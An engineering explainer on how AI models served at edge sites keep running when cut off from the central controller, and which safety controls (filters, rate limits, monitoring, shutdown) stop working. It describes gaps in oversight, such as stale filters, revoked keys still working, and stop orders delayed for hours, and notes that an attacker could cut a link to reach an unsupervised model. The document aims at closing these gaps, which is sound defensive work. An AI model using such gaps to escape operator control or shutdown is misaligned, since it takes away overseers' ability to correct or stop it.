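# Keeping AI Models and Their Safety Controls Running When a Site Loses Its Central Controller

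## Partitions, control planes and the four safety controls

Edge computing means running software on machines near its users, in factories, shops or small regional data centres, instead of in one large central facility. These machines sometimes lose contact with the centre, so engineers have long built them to carry on with the last instructions they stored, a design known as edge autonomy. Operators now run large AI models at scattered sites as well. *Solyx AI Grid* (2026), a study of how to route requests between such sites, describes many operators that own or lease processors in several distant places. Users benefit when a model keeps answering through a network failure, but some or all of the checks on that model may run at the centre, where the site can no longer reach them.

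### How a served model runs

Serving a model means keeping it loaded on graphics processors (GPUs) and computing replies as requests come in. Engineers call this computation inference and measure it in tokens, the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. A site usually groups its machines into a cluster, which has two parts with very different jobs.

The terms "data plane" and "control plane" come from network routers. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that a router's data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. In a cluster that serves a model, the data plane answers users' requests. *AIBrix* (2025) describes a fairly typical layout in an open-source system for serving language models. A gateway checks each request against the customer's limits and picks a copy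 of the model to handle it, perhaps the copy with the shortest queue or the one that already holds part of the conversation in memory. An inference engine on the machine running that copy then generates the reply.

The control plane determines what runs on each machine. Many operators use Kubernetes, an open-source cluster manager. OpenAI reported running hundreds of Kubernetes clusters in *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, its write-up of a December 2024 outage. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the control plane contains an API server that receives commands, a store that holds the cluster's data, and a scheduler that assigns each new workload to a machine. An agent on each machine, the kubelet, keeps the assigned workloads running. The control plane in *AIBrix* also handles tasks specific to language models, such as registering new models and adjusting the number of copies with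 demand.

AWS deliberately keeps its data planes simple and expects them to fail less often than its control planes, which have many more components. This suggests that a model may stay up during a failure that prevents operators from changing what it is doing.

An operator with many sites may add a central controller, a layer above the control plane that sends settings, limits and commands to every site. When the link to the centre fails, a site that houses its own control plane loses only the central controller, while a site whose control plane is also at the centre loses both.

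Papers differ in what they call the control plane. *AIBrix* counts its gateway, which enforces limits on tokens and requests per minute, as part of the data plane. *LLMoxie* (2026), which describes a framework for using AI in scientific programming, has a gateway that applies the same kinds of limit but calls it the control plane. The labels on an architecture diagram are therefore a poor guide to what will keep working when a link breaks. That depends on which machine runs each check and where the data for the check is stored.

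### Partitions

A partition is a network failure that splits machines into groups. Machines within a group can still reach each other, but no messages pass between groups. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, stresses how narrow this definition is. The machines are healthy, so a site that a partition has cut off from its central controller may still have full power, working GPUs and customers who can reach it.

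Partitions are also not rare, and some last a long time. *The Network Is Reliable* (Bailis and Kingsbury, 2014) collects reports of them, including a study of five years of operation in CENIC, a Californian network with more than 200 routers. Over that period, CENIC had over 508 partitions that isolated some machines from others. Those with software causes had a median length of 2.7 minutes, while those with hardware causes had a median of 32 minutes but an average above 8 hours, because a few lasted for days. These numbers are old and come from one network, so they are a poor basis for predicting outages at a particular site, but they do show that plans should cover outages of several hours.

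During a partition, a site sees only that messages have stopped arriving, which can have more than one cause. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), studied systems in which messages can take arbitrarily long and machines share no clock. They pointed out that a process in such a system cannot tell whether another has stopped or is just very slow. They proved that if even one process may stop without warning, no protocol for such a system can guarantee that the rest will ever reach agreement.

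Real systems do have clocks, and they use time-outs. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes the standard scheme. Each machine regularly sends a short message, often called a heartbeat, to show that it is running. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive in time, the receiver adds the sender to a list of suspects. If a heartbeat arrives later, the receiver removes the sender from the list and lengthens the time-out. A time-out never justifies more than a suspicion, because even on a network where every delivered message takes under a second, ten seconds of silence could equally mean a dead machine or a cut cable.

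A server can also keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped working. Bailis and Kingsbury describe a faulty network card that dropped incoming packets but still sent outgoing ones. The main server could no longer handle requests, but its heartbeats still reached the standby, so the standby never took over. The service was down for five hours.

When a site and its central controller lose contact, the site can't tell whether the controller has crashed or the link has broken. Staff at the centre can't tell whether the site has lost power or is still answering thousands of people. For an AI operator, this second uncertainty seems worse, because a site that is still running needs supervision.

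### The CAP result

In 2000 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. The conjecture is usually called CAP. Gilbert and Lynch proved a precise version in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

Their theorem concerns a single stored value that clients can read or overwrite at any machine, or node. It uses three definitions:

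- Consistency means that all reads and writes behave as if one node handled them one at a time. A read that starts after a write has finished must return the new value, or a newer one.
- Availability means that every request to a working node eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that the other two guarantees hold even when the network loses any number of messages.

The theorem states that in an asynchronous network, where nodes have no clocks and act only on local computation and the messages they receive, no algorithm can guarantee both consistency and availability in all fair executions, including those in which messages go missing. (An execution is fair, roughly, if every working node keeps getting its turn to act.)

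The proof needs only two nodes. Suppose node A is at an operator's headquarters, node B is at a remote site, and both store a customer's limit of 10 million tokens per hour. The link between them fails. An engineer at headquarters then lowers the limit to 1 million. To stay available, A must complete that write, even though no message can reach B. A minute later, a program at the remote site reads the limit from B, which must also respond to stay available. B has received exactly the same messages as it would have if the engineer had changed nothing, in which case 10 million would be the only correct answer. B must therefore return 10 million here too. That answer is wrong because the write had already finished, so the system is not consistent.

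B can wait to answer until the link returns, or A can delay the write, but either choice sacrifices availability. Otherwise, B answers from its stored copy, and the operator accepts that the copy may be out of date.

Gilbert and Lynch prove that the same impossibility holds even when nodes have timers and every message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. Timers still help, because a node can query the centre, wait for the longest possible round trip, and fall back on its stored value only if no reply comes. Answers are then stale only when the network loses messages. Without clocks, even that guarantee is impossible, because a node cannot tell a lost message from a late one. Gilbert and Lynch also define a weaker form of consistency that allows stale answers during a partition but limits how long they may persist once messages flow again.

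Under the CAP theorem, a system can be both consistent and available while the network is whole, but must give up one of the two during a partition. Kleppmann explains that the common summary, "pick two of three", is misleading because partition tolerance is an assumption about which faults can happen, and a designer whose sites depend on long-distance links can't realistically avoid making it. Kleppmann also distinguishes availability in the theorem from the everyday meaning, the percentage of time a service is up. The theorem sets no deadline, so a node that waits out a six-hour partition and then replies has technically responded, although for a customer in a chat window such a delay amounts to a refusal.

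The theorem is narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies only where a correct answer depends on a value that someone elsewhere may have just changed. A site that loses contact with the centre can still multiply matrices, but it may not be able to respect a limit that someone lowered a minute ago.

### Split-brain and leases

Split-brain occurs when two sides of a partition each act as the sole authority, for example when a standby server takes over from a primary that is still running. Bailis and Kingsbury describe a 90-second partition at the code-hosting company GitHub in 2012 that left both servers active in some pairs. Each server in those pairs had sent the other an order to shut down, and both orders took effect when the network recovered. Repairs took five hours. One defence is to give each new grant of authority a higher number than the last, called a fencing token, so that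 machines can refuse orders from an outdated holder.

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for cached files. With a ten-second lease, a workstation may reuse its copy of a file for ten seconds without asking the server, and the server delays any change to the file until the workstation approves or the lease expires. If the workstation loses its network connection, the server only has to wait for the lease to expire, provided that their clocks run at nearly the same speed.

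### The four controls

Operators attach many kinds of check to a served model, but four of them provide most of the safety. Each depends on the central controller in a different way, even when the network is working normally.

A safety filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, or harmful replies before they reach the user. It is often a second, smaller model (a guard model) that sorts text into allowed and forbidden categories. Some operators run it beside the main model, and others run it as a shared service that every site calls over the network. Either way, the centre normally supplies the filter's rules and thresholds, and sends updates when someone finds a way around it.

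Rate limits cap how much a customer may use in a given period. Ordinary web services count requests, but *AIBrix* points out that this suits language models poorly because the length of inputs and outputs varies enormously. Limits in tokens fit better. *LLMoxie* adds budgets for each user and team. Operators impose limits mainly to protect capacity and control costs, but limits also restrain misuse by bounding how much harmful text one account can extract and how many times it can try to get past the filter. Enforcing one limit across several sites requires a running total of usage at all of them.

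Monitoring collects logs and measurements from every machine so that software and staff can spot trouble. This data usually goes to a central store, which the Kubernetes documentation lists among the standard additions to a cluster. Some patterns are visible only there. For example, an attacker who spreads requests over ten sites may look unremarkable at each one. Someone must also read the alerts and act on them by suspending the account or tightening a filter.

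Shutdown is the operator's ability to stop a model or one version of it. In a Kubernetes cluster, an engineer typically sets the number of copies to zero through the API server, and the kubelet on each machine then stops the copies running there. Every step has to work, because a kubelet keeps its workloads running unless it is instructed to stop them.

### Twenty sites, one of them cut off

Suppose an operator has 20 sites, each with 64 GPUs that together produce 50,000 tokens a second, or 180 million an hour. These figures are illustrative, and real throughput depends heavily on the model and the hardware. One customer is limited to a total of 10 million tokens an hour across all 20 sites. That is under 6 per cent of what a single site can produce in an hour, so one site serving only this customer at full capacity would reach the hourly limit in 200 seconds.

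Now one site loses its link to the central controller for six hours, but its GPUs still work and local users can still reach it. AWS's *Static stability* describes the behaviour a good engineer would aim for here, in which the data plane keeps its existing state and continues working. At full load, the site will produce 1.08 billion tokens before the link returns. If staff at the centre revoke a customer's access in the second hour, or order the model stopped in the third, the message will not arrive. Which of the four controls still work at that site, and for how long?

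## How edge computing keeps disconnected machines running

The four controls matter at the cut-off site only if the model is still running there. A site with its own control plane can keep running almost normally, so edge-computing projects mostly deal with the harder case, where a central control plane manages the site's machines. Suppose the operator runs all 20 sites as one Kubernetes cluster of 160 machines, with each site's 64 GPUs in eight machines, and the link to one site breaks.

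### What standard Kubernetes does when a machine goes silent

In Kubernetes, a machine is a node, and the smallest unit of running software is a pod, which is one or more containers that run together. Here, each pod holds one copy of the model. The kubelet on each node sends heartbeats by renewing a small record, called a Lease, at the API server. According to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, it renews the Lease every 10 seconds and, if a renewal fails, retries after pauses that grow from 200 milliseconds to 7 seconds. Despite the name, a node whose Lease runs out loses no permission, and only the control plane reacts.

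At the centre, the node controller checks the state of every node every five seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Nodes*. After 50 seconds without a heartbeat, it changes the node's "Ready" condition to "Unknown". It also adds a taint, a mark that stops the scheduler from sending new pods to the node and requires the pods already there to leave unless they have an exemption, called a toleration. Under the defaults in Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations*, each pod gets a 300-second toleration for this taint. After that, the control plane evicts the pods, marking them for deletion and creating replacements on other nodes.

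| Time since the last heartbeat | Control plane at the centre | Cut-off node |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Misses the first renewal | Keeps serving and retries |
| About 50 seconds | Marks the node "Unknown" and sends it no new pods | Keeps serving |
| About 5 minutes 50 seconds | Marks the pods for deletion and creates replacements | Keeps serving |
| Six hours, when the link returns | Delivers the deletion order | Stops the pods |

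Many older accounts give these times as 10 seconds, 40 seconds and five minutes, which were the defaults when Kubernetes' *KEP-589* proposed the Lease heartbeat. The 40-second default is now 50 seconds, and the other two are unchanged. *Update KCM node-monitor-grace-period*, an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, links the change to version 1.32. Vendors' versions of Kubernetes differ, and Red Hat has used 55 seconds in at least one release. Version 1.37 added new ways to report a node's state, but Kubernetes (2026) still recommends taints and similar tools for controlling eviction. A ten-second difference won't matter in a six-hour outage, but it could matter on a link that often drops for 45 seconds.

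The deletion order can't reach the disconnected node, so its pods keep running. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, a guide based on tests of Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, notes that administrators see these pods as "Terminating" until the node reconnects. Staff at the centre could easily think the model is shutting down when it is still serving users.

If the other 19 sites have free GPUs, the replacements start there, and the operator temporarily has more copies of the model than it wanted. Otherwise the replacements wait. When the link returns, the eight kubelets receive an order almost six hours old and stop the copies that served customers throughout the outage. The site then has no model until the scheduler places new copies there and they finish loading.

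Kubernetes is more cautious with StatefulSets, which manage pods with fixed identities, such as the members of a database. Two pods with the same identity could corrupt data. According to *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, Kubernetes therefore doesn't replace a pod until the node confirms that the old pod has stopped, unless an administrator deletes the node's record or force-deletes the pod. Force-deleting a pod that is still running can create a duplicate.

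The node controller also limits how fast it evicts pods. It normally evicts them from at most one node every 10 seconds, so the eight machines would take a little over a minute. If every node in the cluster stops reporting at once, it evicts nothing, because the most likely explanation is a fault in the centre's own connection. The loss of one site in 20 doesn't trigger that rule. Kubernetes and AWS both describe eviction at normal speed when one whole zone (a group of nodes that administrators have labelled as being in one location) disappears while the others stay healthy. Red Hat's *Remote worker nodes on the network edge* describes the opposite for OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes, in which a fully disconnected zone gets no taint. An operator can find out what a particular cluster will do by disconnecting a site and observing the result.

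A restart during the outage causes a different problem, because the standard kubelet keeps pod definitions only in memory and fetches them from the API server when it starts. If the site loses power for a minute halfway through the outage, the machines come back on, but their kubelets have no list of what to run, so the model stays down for the remaining three hours. AWS warns that staff at the site can't start the pods by hand with local tools either.

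Standard Kubernetes has partial remedies for both problems. Red Hat recommends daemon sets, which run one pod on each chosen node. Kubernetes never evicts these pods when their node becomes unreachable, but they don't restart if the node reboots while offline. Static pods can restart after an offline reboot because the kubelet manages them without the API server. However, they can't use Kubernetes' stores of passwords and settings, and AWS advises against them for most applications.

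### How KubeEdge and OpenYurt change this

Edge software often has to run in a particular place, so moving it off a node that loses contact makes less sense than it would if any node could do the job. Software that serves one road intersection, an example from Alibaba Cloud's *Achieving Business Continuity at the Edge with OpenYurt*, is no use on a machine in another town. Giant Swarm's *Kubernetes at the Edge* (2026), a blog post from a company that runs Kubernetes for clients, calls Kubernetes' default of evicting work from such nodes "exactly wrong at the edge".

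KubeEdge, which Huawei started in 2018, and OpenYurt, which Alibaba Cloud released in 2020, are open-source projects that adapt Kubernetes to sites that can lose contact with their central controller. Both store workload definitions on the node, use them to restart workloads without the cloud, and prevent or delay eviction.

KubeEdge replaces the kubelet with its own agent, which needs only about 70 MB of memory. The agent's EdgeHub module maintains the connection to the cloud and passes instructions to start pods to the MetaManager module. According to KubeEdge's *MetaManager*, this module saves each instruction in a small SQLite database on the node before forwarding it to edged, the part of the agent that starts the pod. Because the instruction is on disk before the pod starts, the agent can read it back after a power cut without contacting the cloud. KubeEdge's *Kubernetes Native Edge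 Computing Framework* says applications will run normally even if a node restarts while offline.

When a KubeEdge node disconnects, its pods stay assigned to it. Giant Swarm says this avoids split-brain, and it does prevent a second copy from starting elsewhere. But the centre and the site can still have conflicting information about whether the original copy should be running.

OpenYurt keeps the standard kubelet and adds a proxy on the node, YurtHub, between the kubelet and the API server. YurtHub saves the data that passes through it. If the kubelet restarts while the cloud is out of reach, YurtHub supplies the saved pod definitions. Xinsheng (2020), an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, explains that the developers also considered rebuilding the kubelet to store this data itself. Keeping the original makes OpenYurt use more resources than a purpose-built agent, which matters on a small industrial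 computer but very little on a server full of GPUs. Xinsheng adds that YurtHub is designed to leave its saved data unchanged during a disconnection. The node continues on its last known settings, which engineers call failing static, and gets newer ones when the network recovers.

Since eviction starts at the centre, OpenYurt suppresses it there. An administrator can set how long the control plane should wait before it evicts pods from a particular node. The example in OpenYurt's *Configure node autonomy* uses 24 hours:

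```
kubectl annotate node my-edge-node node.openyurt.io/autonomy-duration="24h"
```

With this setting on all eight machines, a six-hour outage causes no evictions, and no old deletion orders are waiting when the link returns. A value of "0" means the control plane never evicts pods for missed heartbeats. OpenYurt's *Node Autonomy* describes an earlier version of the feature that had only an on/off switch, and turning it on prevented these evictions indefinitely.

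A model can keep running at a disconnected site after the autonomy duration ends. If the duration is 24 hours and the outage lasts 30, the control plane marks the pods for deletion after 24 hours and creates replacements, but the deletion order can't reach the site, so the model there keeps running. Alibaba Cloud's *Configure edge node autonomy*, the guide to its commercial version, describes pods as "forcibly evicted from the edge node" when the time runs out, which sounds more like a local stop. Relying on that without a test would be unwise, because ordinary eviction needs a connection. The commercial version also leaves autonomy off by default, and if an administrator turns it on without choosing a duration, it lasts indefinitely.

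OpenYurt can also prevent eviction by having one node send heartbeats for a neighbour that has lost its link to the cloud. This helps when one machine has a bad connection, but not at the example site, where all eight machines have lost the same link.

Companies already use these methods for AI. Huawei's *MindEdge Framework Architecture* describes a system, built on KubeEdge's agent, in which an inference service keeps running when the link breaks and recovers by itself after a restart. To run a large language model this way, the operator must also keep the model's weights and software on disks at the site, because Alibaba Cloud's local cache contains only data from the API server, such as pod definitions and settings. A one-minute power cut halfway through the outage then interrupts service only until the model reloads. Without those local files, the node would need to download hundreds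 of gigabytes from the centre, which it can't reach, and the site would lose the remaining three hours of service, or 540 million tokens at full load.

### What the pattern takes for granted

Edge autonomy assumes that the last instructions will stay acceptable, that the main harm is a stopped workload, and that nobody will need to withdraw permission during the outage. These assumptions are reasonable for a toll gate. KubeEdge describes a toll system on Chinese highways with nearly 100,000 edge nodes, some in provinces where bandwidth is as low as 3 megabits per second. Disconnections are frequent on some roads, so the gates have to work offline.

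A toll gate identifies vehicles and records tolls, and instructions from six hours ago will usually still be right. If the price changed during the outage, the operator can correct the bills later. If someone's account should have been blocked, the operator loses a few tolls. Stopping the gate is worse because the toll data is lost permanently. To limit these losses, the project's engineers cut interruptions during software updates from minutes to less than 10 seconds.

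A temperature sensor on a factory furnace is an even easier case. The right alarm threshold depends on the furnace, which hasn't changed since the link broke. If the sensor stops, staff may not notice that the furnace is overheating. If it gives false readings, someone on the factory floor can unplug it.

Ordinary workloads do sometimes break the assumptions. Alibaba Cloud provides a tool for emergency changes on offline nodes, so its customers evidently can't always wait for the link to return. The company's *Maintain offline edge nodes with edgeadm* lists uses that include rolling back a faulty software image and replacing a compromised password. The cloud's settings overwrite these local changes when the node reconnects, and the tool only helps if someone can reach the node by another route.

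The pattern works much less well for a general-purpose model that answers strangers. Users can type anything, and some deliberately look for requests the operator failed to anticipate. Suppose that an hour into the outage, someone publishes a prompt that gets past the safety filter, and the operator updates the filter at the 19 connected sites. The disconnected site still has its old settings, which are no longer good enough, and it is now the only site where the prompt works.

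I think there is a fairly good argument for leaving the model on during a short outage. The model and filter are the same ones the operator considered safe that morning, and most users only want help with emails and spreadsheets. The argument gets weaker as the hours pass and new attacks appear. It is also weaker if an attacker can cause the outage, since anyone who wants an unsupervised model then has a reason to cut the link.

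Stopping an AI model may also do less harm than stopping a toll gate. A user with a working internet connection can often reach a model at another site, if there is spare capacity, whereas a driver can't use a gate in another province. A ship or a remote hospital may have no alternative, and then the case for continuing is much stronger. However, a model's mistakes while running can be harder to repair than a wrong toll, which an operator can refund, because no one can take back instructions for an attack after someone has copied them.

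The assumption about permission is the least reliable, because operators of public models routinely suspend accounts and withdraw faulty versions. In the example, staff revoke a customer's access in the second hour. The customer can still use the disconnected site for at least four more hours and generate at least 40 million tokens, even if the site enforces the hourly limit perfectly. If staff issue a stop order in the third hour, the model can produce at least another 540 million tokens at full load before the order arrives.

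Not all AI models raise these problems. Giant Swarm mentions a satellite with a small onboard model that discards photographs spoiled by cloud. That model is much more like the furnace sensor than a public chatbot. A language model that 30 known employees use to search repair manuals is somewhere in between. The important differences are who can send requests and what someone could do with the answers.

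Edge autonomy can therefore keep an AI model serving in almost the same way as any other workload, provided that the weights and software are on site. Keeping authority over the model is a separate problem. Losing that authority over a toll gate for a few hours is usually tolerable, but the operator of a public model needs a way to limit or end the site's permission that doesn't depend on a message from the centre. Neither a local store of pod definitions nor a 24-hour delay before eviction provides one.

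## Finding which controls depend on the central controller

An operator has to know which controls depend on the central controller before it can give a site its own way to limit or end a model's permission. Even the engineers who built a system may not know. OpenAI discovered one such dependency on 11 December 2024, when ChatGPT, its API and its video service Sora all failed for hours.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

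The outage began with a new telemetry service, software that collects measurements. OpenAI wanted to improve reliability by giving engineers a better view of its Kubernetes control planes. According to OpenAI, engineers tested the service on 10 December in a staging cluster, a trial copy of the real system, and saw no problems. They deployed it everywhere the next afternoon.

The new service made every node send resource-intensive queries to the API servers, and each query took more work in a bigger cluster. If the work per query is proportional to the number of nodes, the total load grows with the square of that number, so a cluster of 5,000 nodes puts 10,000 times as much load on its API servers as a cluster of 50. *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) gives a likely reason that queries take more work in bigger clusters. Kubernetes' data store doesn't index pods by node, so a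 request for one node's pods can make it read every pod in the cluster and discard the rest.

The load took down the control planes of most of the large clusters. A model can keep computing without a control plane, but OpenAI's services found one another through DNS, which turns names into network addresses, and DNS depended on the control plane. Nobody noticed at first because each node had cached recent DNS answers. Those answers expired over the next 20 minutes, while the rollout continued. Once the caches were empty, the nodes sent far more queries to the DNS servers, which put more load on the control planes.

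| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | Engineers merge the change and deployment starts |
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The change reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers see minor problems; engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers start moving traffic to healthy clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
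| 5:36 to 5:45 pm | The API, then ChatGPT, largely recover |
| 7:38 pm | All clusters have recovered |

Engineers knew the cause three minutes after the alerts, but the first cluster took another 80 minutes to recover. They had to remove the telemetry service, which required the API servers, and those were too overloaded to respond. The engineers simultaneously shrank clusters, blocked network access to the administrative interface and added API server capacity until they could get a command through. Some clusters then stayed slow because many services were downloading files at once.

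Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* compares the OpenAI outage to Facebook's 2021 outage, in which the loss of DNS also broke the tools engineers needed to fix it. For controlling AI models, the engineers' loss of access matters more than the downtime. Engineers usually stop a model in Kubernetes through the same API servers, so they probably couldn't have stopped one that way during the outage.

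OpenAI wrote that DNS resolution requires the API server, but Mauskop, who works at the hosting company Render, says this "isn't quite right". Kubernetes clusters commonly use a DNS server called CoreDNS, which holds its records in memory and can answer from them while the API server is down. CoreDNS does need the API server when it starts. According to its documentation, it waits up to five seconds for a connection, then returns an error for any Kubernetes record it hasn't loaded.

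In January 2022, Render's staff rebooted some overloaded control plane machines that also ran the DNS servers. The DNS servers couldn't start again, and requests to healthy services began to fail. Mauskop suspects that OpenAI's DNS servers restarted too, since a standard installation tool puts them on control plane machines by default. A post on ahmet.im, an engineer's blog, suggests instead that OpenAI had a custom DNS server. If Mauskop is right, even a very long test without the control plane would have revealed the fault only if someone had restarted a DNS server during it. Render moved its DNS servers to other machines, and when several of its control planes failed together in May 2024, running services were largely unaffected.

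OpenAI promised five remedies:

- It would roll out infrastructure changes in phases and monitor the health of the control planes as well as the services.
- It would test whether the data plane can survive for longer without the control plane, and deliberately deploy bad changes to check that its systems catch them.
- It would build "break-glass" access, an emergency route to the API servers that works in any circumstances.
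- It would remove the data plane's dependence on the control plane, including for DNS.
- It would speed up cluster start-up and regularly practise replacing a whole cluster.

The phased rollout helps only if the phases are long enough. The post on ahmet.im describes updating one region at a time and waiting 30 to 60 minutes between batches. That wait would have outlasted OpenAI's 20-minute caches, so the first batch would have failed before the second began.

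### What OpenAI has reported since

Emergency access was a problem again six months later. On 9 June 2025, an automatic update removed all network routes from many GPU machines. ChatGPT's error rate reached about 35 per cent, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. OpenAI said recovery took longer because it lacked break-glass tools for reconnecting the machines. The emergency access it had promised in December was to API servers, which requires a different tool, so an operator needs an emergency route for each kind of failure.

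The following month, a faulty code change reached a control plane cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), the cluster also managed some production models, and ChatGPT search had more errors than usual for about 35 minutes. A list of the models each cluster managed would have shown the risk beforehand.

Two failures in 2026 affected safety controls directly. On 2 June, a service that supports rate limiting became unhealthy, and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, wrongly rejected requests as over the limit (OpenAI, 2026). On 23 July, a cloud provider's faulty maintenance cut network routes in and out of one region. OpenAI (2026) lists image moderation among the affected functions but doesn't say whether images went unchecked or users just got errors. It also promised more testing of regional traffic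 loss, a kind of test it had announced in December 2024 and was still working on 19 months later.

### Tracing one request

An operator can find many of these dependencies by following one ordinary request through the site, from the user's initial name lookup to the stored log entry. At each step, an engineer records every call that leaves the site, every cached value that temporarily replaces such a call, and every credential that expires. For each one, the engineer also needs to note where the remote service runs, how long the local copy lasts, what the software does when the call fails, and whether it makes the call again at startup.

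Tracing tools can tag a request and log each service that handles it, but they miss background work such as renewing credentials. The site's router can reveal this work by recording every outgoing connection for a week or so, which is long enough to include jobs that run only once a day. Someone then matches each destination to an entry in the inventory, and any destination that nobody can explain means the inventory is incomplete.

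The engineer should also trace a settings change, a stop command and a machine starting from power-off. These use different connections than a user's request does, and they matter more to the safety controls.

| Dependency | What can hide it at first | What can go wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Service discovery | Cached DNS answers | Services can't find one another |
| Certificates and machine credentials | Those already issued | They expire and the site can't renew them |
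| Clock | Each machine's own clock | A restart sets the wrong date, and valid certificates fail |
| Customer identity | Existing sessions and approved keys | New logins fail, while revoked keys still work |
| Secrets, such as passwords | Copies in memory | A restarted program can't fetch them |
| Model storage | Weights already in GPU memory | A restarted copy can't load |
| Licence check | The last approval | Software refuses to start or renew |
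| Safety filter hosted elsewhere | Cached verdicts | New requests go unchecked or get no answer |
| Shared usage counter | The last known total | The site overspends or refuses everyone |
| Log collection | A local buffer | The buffer fills and entries disappear |

Clock drift itself is a small problem. A typical computer clock might gain or lose about one second in six hours, or 50 parts per million. A log buffer can fail much sooner. At four bytes per token, the example site's 50,000 tokens a second come to 200 kilobytes of text a second, enough to fill a 64-megabyte memory buffer in just over five minutes.

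A site with its own control plane still has dependencies like these. AWS lists them for Outposts, racks of Amazon hardware that customers install in their own buildings. When the link fails, administrators can't log in with Amazon's identity service, so they need a certificate downloaded earlier. Existing web certificates still work, but the site can't replace them. Pods already running behind Amazon's load balancer still receive traffic. The site can create new pods only if the software images are available locally, and the load balancer doesn't send traffic to the new pods until the link returns.

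When the control plane is in the cloud, networking software can also cut users off from a healthy model. AWS's *Best practices for stability through network disconnections* explains that the health check for Cilium, a common networking tool, includes contact with the control plane, so Cilium's agent restarts repeatedly during a disconnection. Traffic inside the site generally still flows, but if Cilium also announces the site's addresses to outside routers, it may stop doing so. AWS's *Application network traffic through network disconnections* adds that the internal routes disappear if a machine reboots and return only after it reconnects. An operator could therefore store the pod definitions and weights locally, as edge autonomy requires, and still have a model nobody can reach after a power cut.

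### How long a test must last

Engineers can check whether their inventory is right by cutting the link to the central controller, but the test has to last long enough for cached data to expire. If OpenAI had cut off its control planes for ten minutes, many of the cached DNS answers would still have worked, and the test could have passed.

Suppose a credential is valid for a time L and the site renews it at intervals of R. When the link breaks, the credential has between L − R and L left. A disconnection test shorter than L − R will end before the credential expires. A test lasting between L − R and L may reveal the expiry, depending on how recently the credential was renewed, and only a test longer than L is certain to reveal it.

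AWS's *Host credentials through network disconnections* describes a system that issues credentials lasting an hour, and a sample log shows a renewal about every 30 minutes. A 45-minute cut would therefore outlast the credential in roughly half of all trials. The credential authenticates a machine to the control plane, so its expiry doesn't stop the model. The effect appears only when the link returns, and the machine may then need up to 30 more minutes to reconnect.

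The test must therefore run longer than any cache entry, certificate or lease in the inventory lasts. When one cache is filled from another, their retention times can add up. If a gateway keeps a customer's status for 20 minutes and gets it from a service that keeps it for an hour, a revoked key may keep working for 80 minutes.

Some lifetimes are too long to wait out during a test. AWS's other credential system allows up to 12 hours, and web certificates often last for months. The operator can shorten these lifetimes for the test, for example by issuing a certificate that expires an hour after the cut. If every lifetime at the example site is an hour or less, a seven-hour test would cover the planned six-hour outage with some margin.

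Another reason OpenAI's staging test missed the fault was that the staging cluster was too small to overload its API servers. A cut-link test avoids this problem because it removes the control plane completely, without having to reproduce what would cause its loss in practice.

### Running the test

AWS's *EKS Hybrid Nodes and network disconnections* advises operators to test their own applications because each may behave differently, and it links to procedures they can adapt. AWS's Outposts guide describes how to simulate a disconnection with firewall rules on the devices that connect the site to the cloud, and recommends doing this before the site goes into production. Blocking traffic there leaves the site's machines connected to each other, whereas unplugging each machine would cut them off from each other too. The rules should silently drop packets, as a broken link does, because an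 immediate refusal makes software fail faster than it would in a real outage. They should also end existing connections, which some firewalls otherwise leave open.

A test of the example site could go as follows:

1. Engineers move customers elsewhere, send a set of test requests and save the results for comparison. One engineer goes to the site with credentials that work offline.
2. They block all traffic between the site and the outside world, except for test users.
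3. They repeat the requests immediately and again after every cache and credential has expired. Each round includes a new login, because old sessions can hide a fault. When an identity database failed on 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that signed-in users could continue using ChatGPT while some others couldn't log in.
4. Staff at the centre revoke a test customer's key, change a filter rule, lower a limit and order the model to stop. The engineer at the site records what happens there.
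5. The engineer restarts one machine, then all eight, including the local DNS server, and repeats the requests.
6. The engineer tries to stop the model without help from the centre.
7. They restore the link and watch the site for at least an hour.

The harmful requests should be ones that the filter reliably blocked before the cut, mixed with harmless requests to detect excessive refusals. It also helps to add a harmless phrase that the filter always blocks, just as antivirus testers use a harmless file that every scanner should flag. If the phrase gets through, the gateway has skipped the filter, and the engineers learn this without generating anything dangerous.

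Engineers need two sites to test a shared limit. If the test limit is 100,000 tokens an hour, they use 60,000 at a connected site and 60,000 at the disconnected one within the same hour. Neither site detects a violation, but the total is 20 per cent over the limit.

The operator must decide beforehand what each control should do when cut off, or there is nothing to compare the results with.

| Control | The site passes if |
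|---|---|
| Safety filter | Every test request gets the same verdict as before the cut, or the fallback that the operator chose in writing, including after the restart |
| Rate limits | Total use stays within the overshoot that the operator accepted, and customers below their limit still get answers |
| Monitoring | Of 1,000 numbered requests, all 1,000 appear in the local log and later at the centre with their original times, and a test alert reaches someone who can act during the cut |
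| Shutdown | The model stops within the planned time without a message from the centre, and the centre shows its state as unknown until the site confirms |

The last criterion would catch pods that Kubernetes labels "Terminating" while they are still running. The test should also record how long the key kept working after it was revoked, since that is the actual delay in cutting off a customer.

Some faults appear only after the link returns. In the July 2026 network failure, service recovered at 11:16 am, but the provider's automatic protection against traffic floods then caused a second disruption. Two days later, engineers rolled back a bad configuration, but OpenAI (2026) reported that an automated deployment reinstated it about an hour and a half after service recovered. Engineers should therefore check the site's filter rules, limits and revoked keys more than once during the hour after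 reconnecting.

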